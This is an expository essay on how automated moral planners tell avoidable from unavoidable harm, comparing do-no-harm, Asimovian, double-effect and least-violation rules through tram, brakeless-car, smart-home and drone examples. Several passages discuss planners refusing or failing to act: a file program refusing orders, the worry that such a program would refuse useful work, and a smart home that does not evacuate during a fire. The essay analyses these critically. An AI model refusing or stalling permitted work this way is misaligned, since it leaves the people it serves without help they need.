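# Preventable and unavoidable harm in moral planning

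## What makes a harm avoidable or unavoidable?

Moral planning is the choice of a course of action under moral rules. A planner, which may be a person, a committee or a computer program, compares the sequences of actions open to it, and the rules determine which are permissible. A harm is avoidable if it follows from only some of these sequences, and unavoidable if it follows from all of them. A rule that ignores this difference can forbid every course of action because each contains an unavoidable harm. It can also excuse an avoidable harm because something bad was bound to happen anyway. Moral philosophers and courts have long argued over such cases. Automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find sequences of actions, has terms for stating the difference exactly.

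### The parts of a planning problem

A planning problem begins with a situation, which is the list of facts that hold at the start. The planner has a set of actions, each of which changes some facts and may need other facts to hold first. Outside events change facts at set times without the planner's action. A plan is a sequence of actions the planner can take from that situation, and the empty plan is to do nothing. The outcome is the list of facts that hold once the plan and the outside events have finished.

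In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, the computer scientists Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel put the philosophers' runaway tram example into these terms. Five people stand on the right-hand track and one on the left, and a lever is set to send the tram right. A bystander's only available action is to pull the lever. The tram advances by itself at two set times, first onto the track the lever selects and then over whoever stands there. Under the empty plan, in which the bystander does nothing, the five die and the one survives. If the bystander pulls the lever before the tram first advances, the one dies and the five survive.

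Lindner and colleagues give every fact a number, which is negative if the fact is morally bad. A harm is a bad fact that holds in the final state, so an injury that heals before the plan ends, such as the cyclist's broken leg, does not count. A modeller who cares about the months in plaster has to add a separate fact ("the cyclist once broke a leg") that remains true after the leg heals. An injury that exists before the planner does anything counts as a harm if it is still there at the end.

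### "This harm" and "some harm or other"

A harm is avoidable if it is present after at least one available plan but not after all of them, and unavoidable if it is present after every available plan. In symbols, let H(p) be the set of harms in the outcome of plan p. A harm h is unavoidable when h belongs to H(p) for every available p, and avoidable when h belongs to H(p) for some p but not for all. To test whether a harm is unavoidable, Lindner and colleagues would give an ordinary planning program a new goal, that the harm be absent at the end. The harm was avoidable if the program finds a plan, and unavoidable if no such plan exists.

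"This harm occurs whatever we do" and "some harm or other occurs whatever we do" both sound as if nothing could have helped, and people easily confuse them. They differ in the order of "some" and "every". The first means that one particular harm is in every H(p). The second means that every H(p) contains some harm, which may be a different one each time. The first claim therefore implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first.

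The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses a case from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that one of her two children will die and that she must decide which. If she refuses to decide, both die. Each child's death is avoidable, since one of Sophie's plans leaves that child alive, but no plan leaves both children alive.

A planner faces a dilemma when every plan ends in at least one harm that some other plan would have avoided. If U is the set of unavoidable harms and H(p) is the set of harms that plan p ends in, this means that every H(p) contains a harm outside U. There is no dilemma exactly when at least one plan ends in only the unavoidable harms.

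Other writers define moral dilemmas differently. In the usual philosophical definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an agent faces a dilemma when it ought to do each of two things and can do each, but cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. The definition through plans does not consider how serious each harm is, so a choice between a broken finger and a death can be a dilemma even though almost everyone would know what to do. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the definition through plans. It defines a dilemma as a situation in which every choice, including doing nothing, is in some way unethical. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, define a "moral conflict" as a situation in which no plan satisfies all of the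 planner's values. This notion is broader, because a single unavoidable harm produces a moral conflict if the planner's values forbid that harm, even when one plan causes no further harm.

### A car without brakes

Suppose a car's brakes fail on a slope. The passenger is bruised under every plan. Staying on course, which is the empty plan, kills a pedestrian. Swerving left breaks a cyclist's leg, and swerving right kills two people. In version A, a fourth plan, steering into a sandbank, causes no harm beyond the bruise. Version B has no sandbank.

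| | Holds after | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's bruise | every plan | unavoidable | unavoidable |
| Pedestrian's death | staying on course | avoidable | avoidable |
| Cyclist's broken leg | swerving left | avoidable | avoidable |
| Deaths of the two people on the right | swerving right | avoidable | avoidable |
| Some harm beyond the bruise, whichever it is | every plan except the sandbank | absent after one plan | present after every plan |
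| Is the planner in a dilemma? | | no | yes |

The four rows for particular harms are the same in both versions, so someone who only checks whether each harm was avoidable will not notice that the sandbank is gone in version B. The difference appears only when one compares whole plans. In version A, the sandbank plan causes only the bruise, while in version B every plan causes the bruise and some other harm. Because of the bruise, some harm occurs in both versions whatever the planner does, so that fact alone cannot identify a dilemma.

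Suppose a driver in version B stays on course and afterwards says "it couldn't be helped." The driver is right about the bruise, and right that somebody besides the passenger was going to get hurt, but wrong about the pedestrian's death.

### Avoiding and causing

None of these definitions mentions a cause. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), most philosophical attempts to define harm have included causation at some level, because people ordinarily speak of "causing harm". It makes sense to separate harm from causation here because the two do not always occur together in practice.

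Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light with a lorry close behind. The lorry hit his car and broke his neck, though he recovered. In their model, the lorry hits the car whether the lorry driver brakes or continues, so the collision was unavoidable for the lorry driver once the uncle had braked. The uncle could have avoided it by driving on. Identifying the lorry as the cause of the injury does not show which of the two people could have prevented it.

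The same paper discusses clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many American states requires the support of both the clemency board and the governor. If both refuse, each refusal is enough to guarantee the execution, yet neither party could have been sure of preventing it, since the other could still refuse. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, give a contrasting example in which three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man's pushing guarantees the fall, and no single man could have stopped it by standing back while the others pushed. Still, each seems at least somewhat responsible. To capture this, Parker and colleagues define a further kind of responsibility. A person bears it if they belong to a group whose joint actions guarantee the result, and the actions of the rest of the group would not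 guarantee it on their own. The three men together could plainly have avoided the fall, so a claim that a harm is avoidable must specify which person or group could avoid it.

Some avoidable harms occur without the planner doing anything to bring them about. The pedestrian dies after the empty plan, and philosophers dispute whether a mere failure to act can be a cause. Parker and colleagues distinguish bringing an outcome about, which means acting so that it follows whatever anyone else does, from letting it happen when one could have prevented it. Neither applies to an outcome that occurs under every possible combination of plans, such as the sunrise in their example. The passenger's bruise is unavoidable in the same way, but the planner's action can still cause it. If the planner swerves left, the swerve itself may throw the passenger against the door.

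### What one has to hold fixed

Whether a harm is avoidable depends on which plans one compares and on what stays constant during the comparison. Grandi and colleagues show this by varying the starting situation of a moral conflict and what the planner's actions can do. An ordinary conflict arises from one particular starting situation. A "physical" conflict arises from every starting situation, given what the planner's actions can do. A "logical" conflict remains even when one also changes what the actions can do, because the values contradict each other, as "keep the door open" and "keep the door shut" would. The car's predicament is an ordinary conflict because it would disappear if the car had working brakes at the start.

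Whether a harm is avoidable depends most obviously on which actions are available, since the sandbank is the only difference between version A and version B. But a planner's list of available actions may be wrong. Rakow and colleagues distinguish an actual conflict from one that an agent merely believes in, where a joint solution exists but the agent has not recognised it. A car whose sensors miss the sandbank is in version A, but its control program plans as if it were in version B. Rakow and colleagues also allow an automated vehicle to hand control to another authority, such as a human driver. Whether the handover counts as an available action, and whether it makes a harmless plan possible, depends on what that human could do in the seconds left.

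The definitions also take outside events as known. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, consider a robot looking after a plant that should get water exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and rain falls in the evening. If the evening rain is taken as given, the second dose was avoidable, because the robot could have left the plant alone. But a robot that does not know whether it will rain has no plan that guarantees exactly one dose.

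Whether a harm is avoidable also depends on when the problem starts. In the tram example, pulling the lever saves the five only if it happens before the tram first advances. If the problem starts one step later, they die under every plan. As long as the outside events are known, a harm can go from avoidable to unavoidable over time but never back, because the remaining plans can only continue from what has already happened. The passenger's bruise, for example, may have been avoidable yesterday through a brake inspection. Philosophers who tie responsibility to avoidability have noticed that they must specify when the person could have avoided the harm. Under a principle of Peter van Inwagen's, which *Reply to van Inwagen* discusses, a person is responsible for a fact only if that person "was once able" to act so that it would not have been a fact. The word "once" means that having this ability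 at any earlier moment meets the condition.

Whether a harm is avoidable depends just as much on how specifically one describes it. If version B had no left swerve, the car would have to hit either the pedestrian or the two people on the right. A death would then be unavoidable, although the pedestrian's death would not be. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) raises the point with polluting factories, one of which could spare the fish in Lake B by dumping its waste in Lake C. If the factory has to dump its waste in one of the lakes and they all have fish, it can avoid killing Lake B's fish but not killing fish altogether.

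Descriptions of harm can be too coarse or too fine. If the left swerve is restored and the only harm listed besides the bruise is "somebody outside the car gets badly hurt", that harm holds after every plan in version B. Version B then contains no avoidable harm and stops being a dilemma, and driving into two people looks no worse than breaking one leg. Recording where the bruise is makes the description too fine. If the sandbank bruises the left shoulder and a swerve to the right bruises the right one, "a bruise on the left shoulder" is avoidable, and version A becomes a dilemma over a difference that the passenger would hardly care about. A sensible description names the victim and the kind of injury, as the table does. Even careful models can be coarser than this. Lindner and colleagues represent the five people on the track by a single variable that is either "alive" or "dead", so their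 model cannot represent an outcome in which three of them survive.

Whether a harm is avoidable also depends on whether the planner may give up the task. In automated planning, a "plan" normally has to reach the goal, and Lindner and colleagues define the word that way. In their tram model, the goal is that the five survive. Every sequence of actions that reaches this goal kills the one man on the left, so if only those sequences count, his death is unavoidable. Under their test for avoidability, however, a sequence need not reach the goal. The man survives if the planner does nothing, so his death is avoidable. This wider reading is better for sorting harms, because on the narrow one a planner could make almost any harm unavoidable by adopting a goal that requires it. For example, if a car's goal included staying on the road, the sandbank would no longer be an option, and version A would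 become version B.

Abandoning a task may count as an option, but it still has drawbacks. Grandi and colleagues describe a hospital robot that is carrying blood and finds a person in its way. Asking the person to move would make the delivery late, while sounding an air-horn would annoy people. They rank prompt delivery on the same list as the robot's values, such as never doing anything dangerous. If the robot stays where it is, it doesn't annoy or endanger anyone with its horn, but it fails to deliver the blood, and that failure is counted alongside the others when plans are compared.

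## What do rules against harm say when every plan harms someone?

The simplest rule against harm permits a plan p only if H(p), the set of harms in its outcome, is empty. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, note that such a ban gives no clear guidance once some harm is inevitable. A single unavoidable harm, however minor, belongs to every H(p), so the ban forbids every plan. In version A of the car without brakes, the sandbank plan leads only to the passenger's unavoidable bruise, but the ban forbids it just as it forbids killing the pedestrian, breaking the cyclist's leg and driving into two people. A planner that followed the ban would have no reason to prefer the sandbank to the two deaths.

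The obvious fix is to excuse harms that the planner could not have avoided. But "could not have avoided" can mean that doing less would not have prevented the harm, or that no other plan would have. Lindner and colleagues turn each reading into a rule. Their do-no-harm rule compares a plan with versions of it that omit some of the planner's own actions, while their Asimovian rule compares it with every other available plan.

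### The do-no-harm rule

To check a plan under the do-no-harm rule, one first runs it together with the outside events and lists the harms that hold at the end. One then reruns it with pauses in place of some of its actions, once for every possible selection, from a single action to all of them. The rule forbids the plan if any listed harm is missing from any of these outcomes, and permits it otherwise.

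Leaving out one action can make a later one impossible. For example, a robot that does not unlock a door cannot walk through it. Lindner and colleagues skip any action that has become impossible and continue with the next. Otherwise, most of the shortened plans would stop partway and there would be nothing to compare.

Checking a plan by leaving out one action at a time is not enough. Suppose a planner puts two lethal doses of poison into the same drink. The victim survives only if both doses are left out, since either one is enough to kill. Lindner and colleagues were thinking of a different case, in which the planner removes a harm that was there at the start and then brings it back, such as by freeing a trapped person and then trapping them again. The victim ends up no worse off than if the planner had done nothing. But if the planner had left out only the second action, the victim would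 be free, so the rule forbids the plan.

In the tram example, the plan that saves the five consists only of pulling the lever. The man on the left would live if the bystander didn't pull it, so the rule forbids pulling. The empty plan, doing nothing, has no actions to leave out. Leaving out an action therefore can't prevent the five deaths, and the rule permits the plan. The rule permits doing nothing in every other situation too, because it separates doing harm from allowing it. It even permits the bystander to pull the lever too late, when the tram is already on the right-hand track, because the five die with or without that pull.

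### The Asimovian rule

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 science-fiction story, forbids robots to hurt people or to stand by while people get hurt. The do-no-harm rule has no clause about inaction, so the Asimovian rule adds one. It permits a plan only if every harm in the outcome would also occur under every other available plan. It therefore forbids a plan if any alternative avoids one of those harms, even if that alternative leads to something far worse.

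One man dies if the bystander pulls the lever, and five people die if the bystander does nothing. Each choice leads to deaths that the other would have avoided, so the Asimovian rule forbids both, and the bystander has no permissible plan.

Unavoidable harms hold after every plan, so every H(p) contains the whole set U of unavoidable harms. The Asimovian rule permits p exactly when H(p) contains no other harms, that is, when H(p) = U. All the plans it permits in a given situation therefore end in the same harms. It also follows that the rule permits at least one plan exactly when the planner is not in a dilemma.

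Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm rule permits every plan that the Asimovian rule permits. Suppose the Asimovian rule permits a plan p. If p's outcome contains no harm, the do-no-harm rule permits p too. If the outcome contains harms, then no available plan avoids any of them, including the plans made by leaving actions out of p. The do-no-harm rule requires only that leaving actions out of p would not avoid any of these harms, so it permits p. The converse is false, because the do-no-harm rule permits the bystander to do nothing and the Asimovian rule does not.

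### Both rules applied to the failed brakes

| Plan | Harm besides the bruise | Flat ban | Do-no-harm rule | Asimovian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on course | pedestrian dies | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Swerving left | cyclist's leg breaks | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Swerving right | two people die | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Steering into the sandbank (version A only) | none | forbids | permits | permits |

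Both newer rules handle the bruise correctly. The passenger gets it whether or not the car swerves, so it doesn't count against swerving into the sandbank.

In version A the do-no-harm rule also permits staying on course, which is hard to accept because the car could steer into the sandbank and save the pedestrian without harming anyone. The rule compares a plan only with shortened versions of that plan. Staying on course has none, so the sandbank does not affect the verdict. The Asimovian rule compares whole plans and permits only the sandbank.

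In version B, without the sandbank, the Asimovian rule permits nothing. This correctly indicates that the planner is in a dilemma, but it treats a broken leg the same as two deaths. Under both rules, it matters only whether a fact is bad, not how large a number Lindner and colleagues attach to it. The do-no-harm rule permits killing the pedestrian in version B but forbids saving the pedestrian if that breaks the cyclist's leg. A planner using the Asimovian rule needs another way to choose among forbidden plans. A planner using the do-no-harm rule also needs another way to choose, but it may never detect this because the rule still permits a plan.

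A defender of the do-no-harm rule could reply that a bystander didn't set the tram going, and that people can always obey a rule that always allows them to stand back. I expect many readers to find this persuasive in the tram case.

The reply is weaker for the car, because the car itself does the killing and "doing nothing" just means continuing on its present course. Suppose the road bends, so that a car nobody steers rolls into the sandbank. Staying on the road now requires steering, and the pedestrian would survive without that action, so the do-no-harm rule forbids it. The four outcomes are the same as before, but the do-no-harm verdict has changed because the road bends. The Asimovian verdict stays the same, since that rule treats the empty plan like any other.

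The do-no-harm rule can also forbid a plan that leaves a harm exactly as it would have been. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, gives an example from a computer game about pushing crates. One crate stands on a railway track, and a train is due. The player walks two squares to the right and pushes a different crate up onto its target. The train hits the first crate, as it would have if the player had done nothing. If the player pauses instead of taking the first step, they end up one square further left, and the same upward push moves the first crate off the track. The player is then standing on the track, but the game doesn't count that as a harm. Because leaving out one action prevents the crash, the rule forbids the original plan, yet it permits the player to do nothing and let the same crash happen.

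Benninger treats this verdict as correct, but it is odd if the rule is meant to ban causing harm, since the player's walk did nothing to bring the train and the crate together. The rule gives this verdict because it tests every selection of actions, which is also how it forbids freeing a victim and then trapping them again.

### Harm used as a means

In a well-known variant of the tram example, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the tram's path. Many people who would pull the lever would not push the man. Neither rule distinguishes between these acts, because the do-no-harm rule forbids both and the Asimovian rule permits no plan in either case.

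Lindner and colleagues therefore define a third rule, which forbids harm only when it is a means to the planner's goal. To test this, one keeps all the actions, deletes the harm from the effects of some of them, and checks whether the plan still achieves the goal. If the man on the left-hand track survived the tram, the five would still be safe, so his death is a side effect and the rule permits pulling the lever. If the large man never landed on the track, the five would die, so the rule forbids pushing him.

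This rule matches many people's sense of which harms are permissible, but it doesn't depend on whether a harm was avoidable. If the car's goal is to spare the pedestrian, the rule permits swerving right, into two people, even in version A, because their deaths contribute nothing to the goal. The rule can also be stricter than the do-no-harm rule. Lindner and colleagues construct a case in which an outside event will cause a harm whatever the planner does. The planner's action causes the same harm earlier, and its goal then depends on the harm having already occurred. The do-no-harm rule permits the action because the harm would occur without it, but the third rule forbids the action because the harm is still a means to the goal.

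The traditional principle of double effect combines this test with others. In Lindner and colleagues' version, no action in the plan may be bad in itself, the goal must include something good and nothing bad, and the good in the final outcome must outweigh the bad. The principle permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man, both because the model classes pushing as bad in itself and because his death is a means.

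### An earlier rule against new harm

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to build Asimov's law into planning programs. They imagined a program that is told to free up disk space and deletes irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. Their remedy is a constraint called "dont-disturb", which the user attaches to a condition, such as that every file either still exists or is on tape. The program may not make the condition false of anything it was true of at the start. Where the condition was already false, the program has no duty to make it true. If somebody's files are supposed to be private and one is already readable by others, the program may leave it readable.

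No set of these constraints can conflict, because they forbid only new violations and a program that does nothing satisfies them all. Even "keep the door open" and "keep the door shut" are compatible as dont-disturb constraints, and together they require the program to leave the door as it found it. This guarantee is useful because no general method can decide whether a set of ordinary constraints in Weld and Etzioni's logical language is consistent.

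Enforcing the constraints also takes little computation. Whenever the program considers adding an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against each constraint, which takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. If an action would delete a file that has no copy, the program must either add an earlier step that copies the file to tape or drop the deletion. If no safe plan remains, the program must refuse the user's order.

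All of this assumes, as Weld and Etzioni openly state, that nothing in the world changes unless the program changes it. If outside events can also change the world, doing nothing may violate a constraint. In version A, the passenger is unhurt at the top of the slope and bruised at the bottom, whatever the car does. Taken literally, a constraint against disturbing the passenger's health would therefore rule out every plan, just as the flat ban does. Lindner and colleagues' comparison with shortened plans avoids this problem because the bruise remains whichever actions one leaves out.

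The two approaches also treat temporary changes differently. A dont-disturb constraint must hold after every step, whereas the do-no-harm rule applies only to the final outcome, so a planner may cause a harm that it later undoes. However, the do-no-harm rule would forbid making the readable file private and then readable again, which Weld and Etzioni's program could do because the file was unprotected at the start.

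Weld and Etzioni mostly set aside the clause about inaction. They considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the program would try to stop users from doing damage, but found several difficulties. The program would lack information about the users' goals, and users would probably find its interventions extremely annoying. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. This last difficulty also applies to the Asimovian rule. A planner with many available actions will often leave in place some harm that another plan would have removed, and the rule then forbids the plan it chose.

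### The cost of checking a plan

Computer scientists rate a problem's difficulty by how fast the work of solving it grows, in the worst case, as the problem gets bigger. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, explains this with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good on its own means checking each one once, but finding the best combination means considering every possible salad, and 30 ingredients make more than a billion. Work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size takes "polynomial time", which computer scientists regard as manageable. The number of salads doubles with each new ingredient, so checking them all soon becomes unmanageable.

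Checking whether the do-no-harm rule permits a plan is in the complexity class co-NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time. To show that the rule forbids a plan, one can name a harm and a set of actions whose omission removes it, then run the plan without those actions to confirm this. No similarly quick way to verify that the rule permits a plan is known. One may have to check every set of actions, and a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ such sets.

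Lindner and colleagues prove that deciding whether the rule permits a plan is co-NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class co-NP. They turn a famous hard puzzle, 3SAT, into a plan. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be made true or false so that every condition is met. The plan starts with one action for each variable, which makes it true. Further actions record which conditions are met. The next-to-last action removes a harm if all the conditions are met, and the last action brings the harm back. (In the printed proof the next-to-last action produces the harm, which must be a slip.) Getting rid of the harm requires leaving out the last action and the actions for whichever variables must be false to meet all the conditions. The rule therefore forbids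 the plan if the puzzle has a solution and permits it otherwise, so a fast way of checking plans would also solve the puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

For the Asimovian rule, checking shortened versions of the plan is not enough, because any available plan might avoid the harm. Deciding whether a plan obeys the rule is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can run the plan, list its harms, and use a planning program to look for a way to avoid each one. A plan that avoids a harm might be extremely long, since n yes-or-no facts can combine into 2ⁿ situations and the plan may have to pass through a great many of them. But the program only has to find out whether such a plan exists, which it can do with a modest number of situations in memory.

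The Asimovian question is also PSPACE-complete. Bylander showed in the 1990s that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a result listed in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the preprint of Stenseke's article. Lindner and colleagues take any planning problem with a single unmet goal and count the unmet goal as a harm. They then check whether the Asimovian rule permits doing nothing. It does only if no plan reaches the goal, so this check is as hard as planning itself. The same check needs no computation under the do-no-harm rule, which always permits doing nothing.

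Later work has found the same difficulty in related questions. Grandi and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a situation is a moral conflict, in which no plan satisfies all of the planner's values. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, point out that comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, while confirming that no plan is better than a given one is PSPACE-complete because it requires a search through the alternatives.

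Such results depend on how one sets up the problem. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius contrast two analyses of rules that judge actions by their type. Lindner and colleagues found that checking a plan against such a rule takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas Reynolds arrived at exponential time in 2005. These results also describe only the worst case. The car in version A has four plans of at most one action each, so a program could quickly list all the outcomes. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows if "perfect" means reaching the right verdict efficiently in every possible situation, but it doesn't show how often the hard situations come up.

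### Searching for a permissible plan

Benninger provides some evidence on this from a program that searches for plans the do-no-harm rule permits. It builds on A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the unfinished plan with the best estimated score. Benninger adds a penalty to the score for each avoidable harm. The program can't discard an unfinished plan just because it contains such a harm, since a later action might still undo it.

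The test used a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto targets. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train that crashes if a crate is on the track. Ordinary A* ignored both and found solutions of five to eight steps, each of which killed the cat or crashed the train. Benninger then ran five variants of the moral search on four levels, with a limit of one hour.

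On the third level, the permissible solution took 22 steps, while the one that killed the cat took five. Three of the variants found the permissible solution in less than a second, and the other two ran out of time. The fourth level was the same except for an unpreventable train crash at the first time step. Only two variants solved it, and they needed between 744 and 851 seconds. The solution was again 22 steps long.

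The unavoidable crash made the search on the fourth level more than a thousand times slower, even though it had no bearing on what the player should do. On the third level, a good plan ends without any harm, so the program can approve it immediately. On the fourth, the crash happens whatever the player does, and the program has to establish that no selection of the player's actions was responsible for it. A plan of 22 steps has 2²², or 4,194,304, selections. The program quickly rejects plans that kill the cat, because it checks early what happens if the player does nothing, and in that case the cat survives. Only the permissible plan needs the full check.

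The evidence is only four small levels and one program, but the remedy seems fairly clear. A planner could identify unavoidable harms beforehand and leave them out of its checks, since they can never make a plan fail the do-no-harm rule. In general, identifying them requires solving the hard planning question behind the Asimovian rule. In Benninger's fourth level it would have been easy, because the crash comes so early that only the player's first move could have affected it.

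Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, avoid the millions of comparisons by simplifying the rule. Their version forbids a plan if a harm is present at the end and is a listed effect of one of the plan's actions. They attach a marker to each harm, which an action switches on when it produces the harm and off when it removes it. The goal then requires that no harm remains with its marker on, so any ordinary planning program can search for permissible plans. For the tram, as under the original rule, the planner may refrain but may not pull the lever. For the car, the verdicts can differ. If the modeller lists the bruise as an effect of steering into the sandbank, the simplified rule forbids the sandbank, although the passenger would have been bruised under every other plan as well.

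## What may a planner do when no plan passes the rule?

A planner may have no permissible plan even when most people would know what to do. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home whose control program follows the principle of double effect. A fire breaks out at night. The home can turn on the lights, start an evacuation, do both or do neither, and the residents can get out only if they can see. The model assigns +10 to their safety and −1 to having the lights on, because the lights use electricity.

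None of the four options passes. If the home neither turns on the lights nor evacuates, it achieves nothing good. If it only turns on the lights, its intended effect is bad. Evacuating in the dark gets nobody out, so its total value is zero, and the principle requires a positive total. Doing both saves everyone, but it uses a bad effect (the lights being on) as a means to a good one, which the principle also forbids. So the home did not evacuate. Its developers had not foreseen this and could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the escape no longer depends on a bad effect.

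Correcting the model helps the next household, but a planner that has no permissible plan while the house is on fire must still choose what to do. It can do nothing, refuse the task, choose the plan with the highest total value, or apply a least-violation rule, which means choosing the plan whose violations are least serious under a stated ranking.

### Doing nothing, refusing and adding up

When no plan passes the rule, the empty plan, in which the machine does nothing, has failed too, so choosing it needs a reason like any other choice. Doing nothing is appealing for a machine that is safe when it stands still, but a smart home that does nothing leaves people in a burning building, and an aircraft running out of fuel cannot stop and wait.

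A planner can refuse the task, but this passes the problem to somebody else. Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting program refuses when it finds no safe plan. Software that planned a robot's movements from a formal list of requirements long did much the same. It either found a strategy that met the whole list or reported failure, as Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) point out in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*. A failure report is useful to an engineer with time to rewrite the list, but much less useful to a vehicle in traffic. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) take an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook requires drivers to leave a metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If somebody has parked badly beside such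 a line, a car in a narrow lane cannot pass without breaking one of the two rules, so if its planner refuses, the car has to wait until the owner of the parked vehicle comes back.

Adding up values always gives an answer. Under the utilitarian rule that Lindner and colleagues define, a plan is permissible if no reachable outcome has a higher total value than the plan's own outcome. The smart home would turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of +9. Under the same rule, the bystander should pull the tram's lever and should also push the large man off the footbridge, because only the total matters. The rule also requires numbers that people may be unable to supply, such as how many broken windows are as bad as a broken leg. Whatever the numbers are, enough small harms can outweigh a grave one.

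A least-violation rule requires only that the planner's rules be ranked by importance. When the planner cannot obey them all, it breaks the least important ones.

### An unmanned aircraft in three emergencies

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives an unmanned aircraft a rule of this kind. The aircraft's control program normally follows ready-made plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the legal code for pilots. It applies ethical reasoning only when none of these plans applies, or when it has tried one and the problem continues. It then requests more options from a separate route planner, which marks each one with the concerns it might violate. The researchers wrote the options for each scenario by hand, so the study tests how the program chooses among plans, not how it finds them.

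The general policy has four concerns, from least to most serious: damage to property, damage to the aircraft, harm to animals and harm to people. Designers translate these into concrete concerns for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. Each concrete concern gets a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation.

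To compare two plans, the program first counts each plan's violations at the most serious rank. The plan with fewer is more ethical, regardless of any violations at lower ranks. If the counts are equal, the program moves to the next rank, and if they are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. The program checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly.

Dennis and colleagues built three emergencies from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

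| Emergency | Option | Concerns at risk (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | turn left | own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| | turn right | own aircraft (1), a person (3) |
| | continue straight on | a manned aircraft (4) |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on | turn left | rule to turn right (2) |
| | return to base | collision with an aircraft (4) |
| | land at once | 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |
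| Fuel runs low | land on an empty public road | 500-foot rule (2), critical infrastructure (4) |
| | land in a field with power lines | own aircraft (1), 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), critical infrastructure (4) |
| | land in a field with people | 500-foot rule (2), people (5) |

When the brakes fail, a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead and a member of the airport staff has strayed to the right of it. The program turns left. Turning left risks two violations and going straight risks only one, but that one is hitting a manned aircraft, which outranks both of the others.

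In the head-on encounter, the Rules of the Air require a turn to the right. The aircraft turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The program then turns the aircraft left, since that breaks only a traffic rule, but the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining options, returning to base and landing, both risk a collision in the air, so they tie at rank 4. Landing is worse at rank 3 because it also endangers objects on the ground. The aircraft therefore returns to base, which works. In the low-fuel case, the program chooses the empty road over the power lines by the same kind of comparison.

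Dennis and colleagues then analyzed the head-on encounter with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system. They let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. The model checker confirmed, for each of the four concerns, that whenever the chosen plan violates the concern, every plan not yet tried violates that concern or one at least as grave. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds. It remained unclear how well the method would handle larger problems.

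These four properties don't guarantee that a program always chooses the best plan. A program that tried the immediate landing before the return to base would satisfy all four, since both plans risk a collision in the air, but it would needlessly endanger things on the ground. Dennis and colleagues add that similar properties can establish the stronger claim. A later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), qualifies the result by stating that the program executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Fisher also describe a check on an emergency landing, in which the model checker went through every combination of landing sites to verify that the aircraft would use a public road only when no empty field was available.

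### From rewards to ranked driving rules

Tůmová and colleagues approached the problem by giving a robot a reward for each requirement it meets, such as visiting a region or staying out of one. The planner looks for the movement with the largest total reward. It considers all the requirements in a single search, because trying every subset would take far more computation. The motivating example is a car that briefly leaves its lane to get round a parked one, because avoiding collisions matters more than staying in lane.

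A planner that maximizes total reward doesn't always follow the ranking of its rules. If keeping three rules earns 5, 3 and 3, the planner would break the most important one to keep the other two, which together earn 6. Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 prevent this, because each is larger than the sum of those below it.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use the same method in a planner that also measures how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. The planner compares trajectories lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The most important rule decides, and a lower rule matters only when two trajectories tie on every rule above it. The planner takes over only when an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs failed plans, has found no trajectory that obeys every rule.

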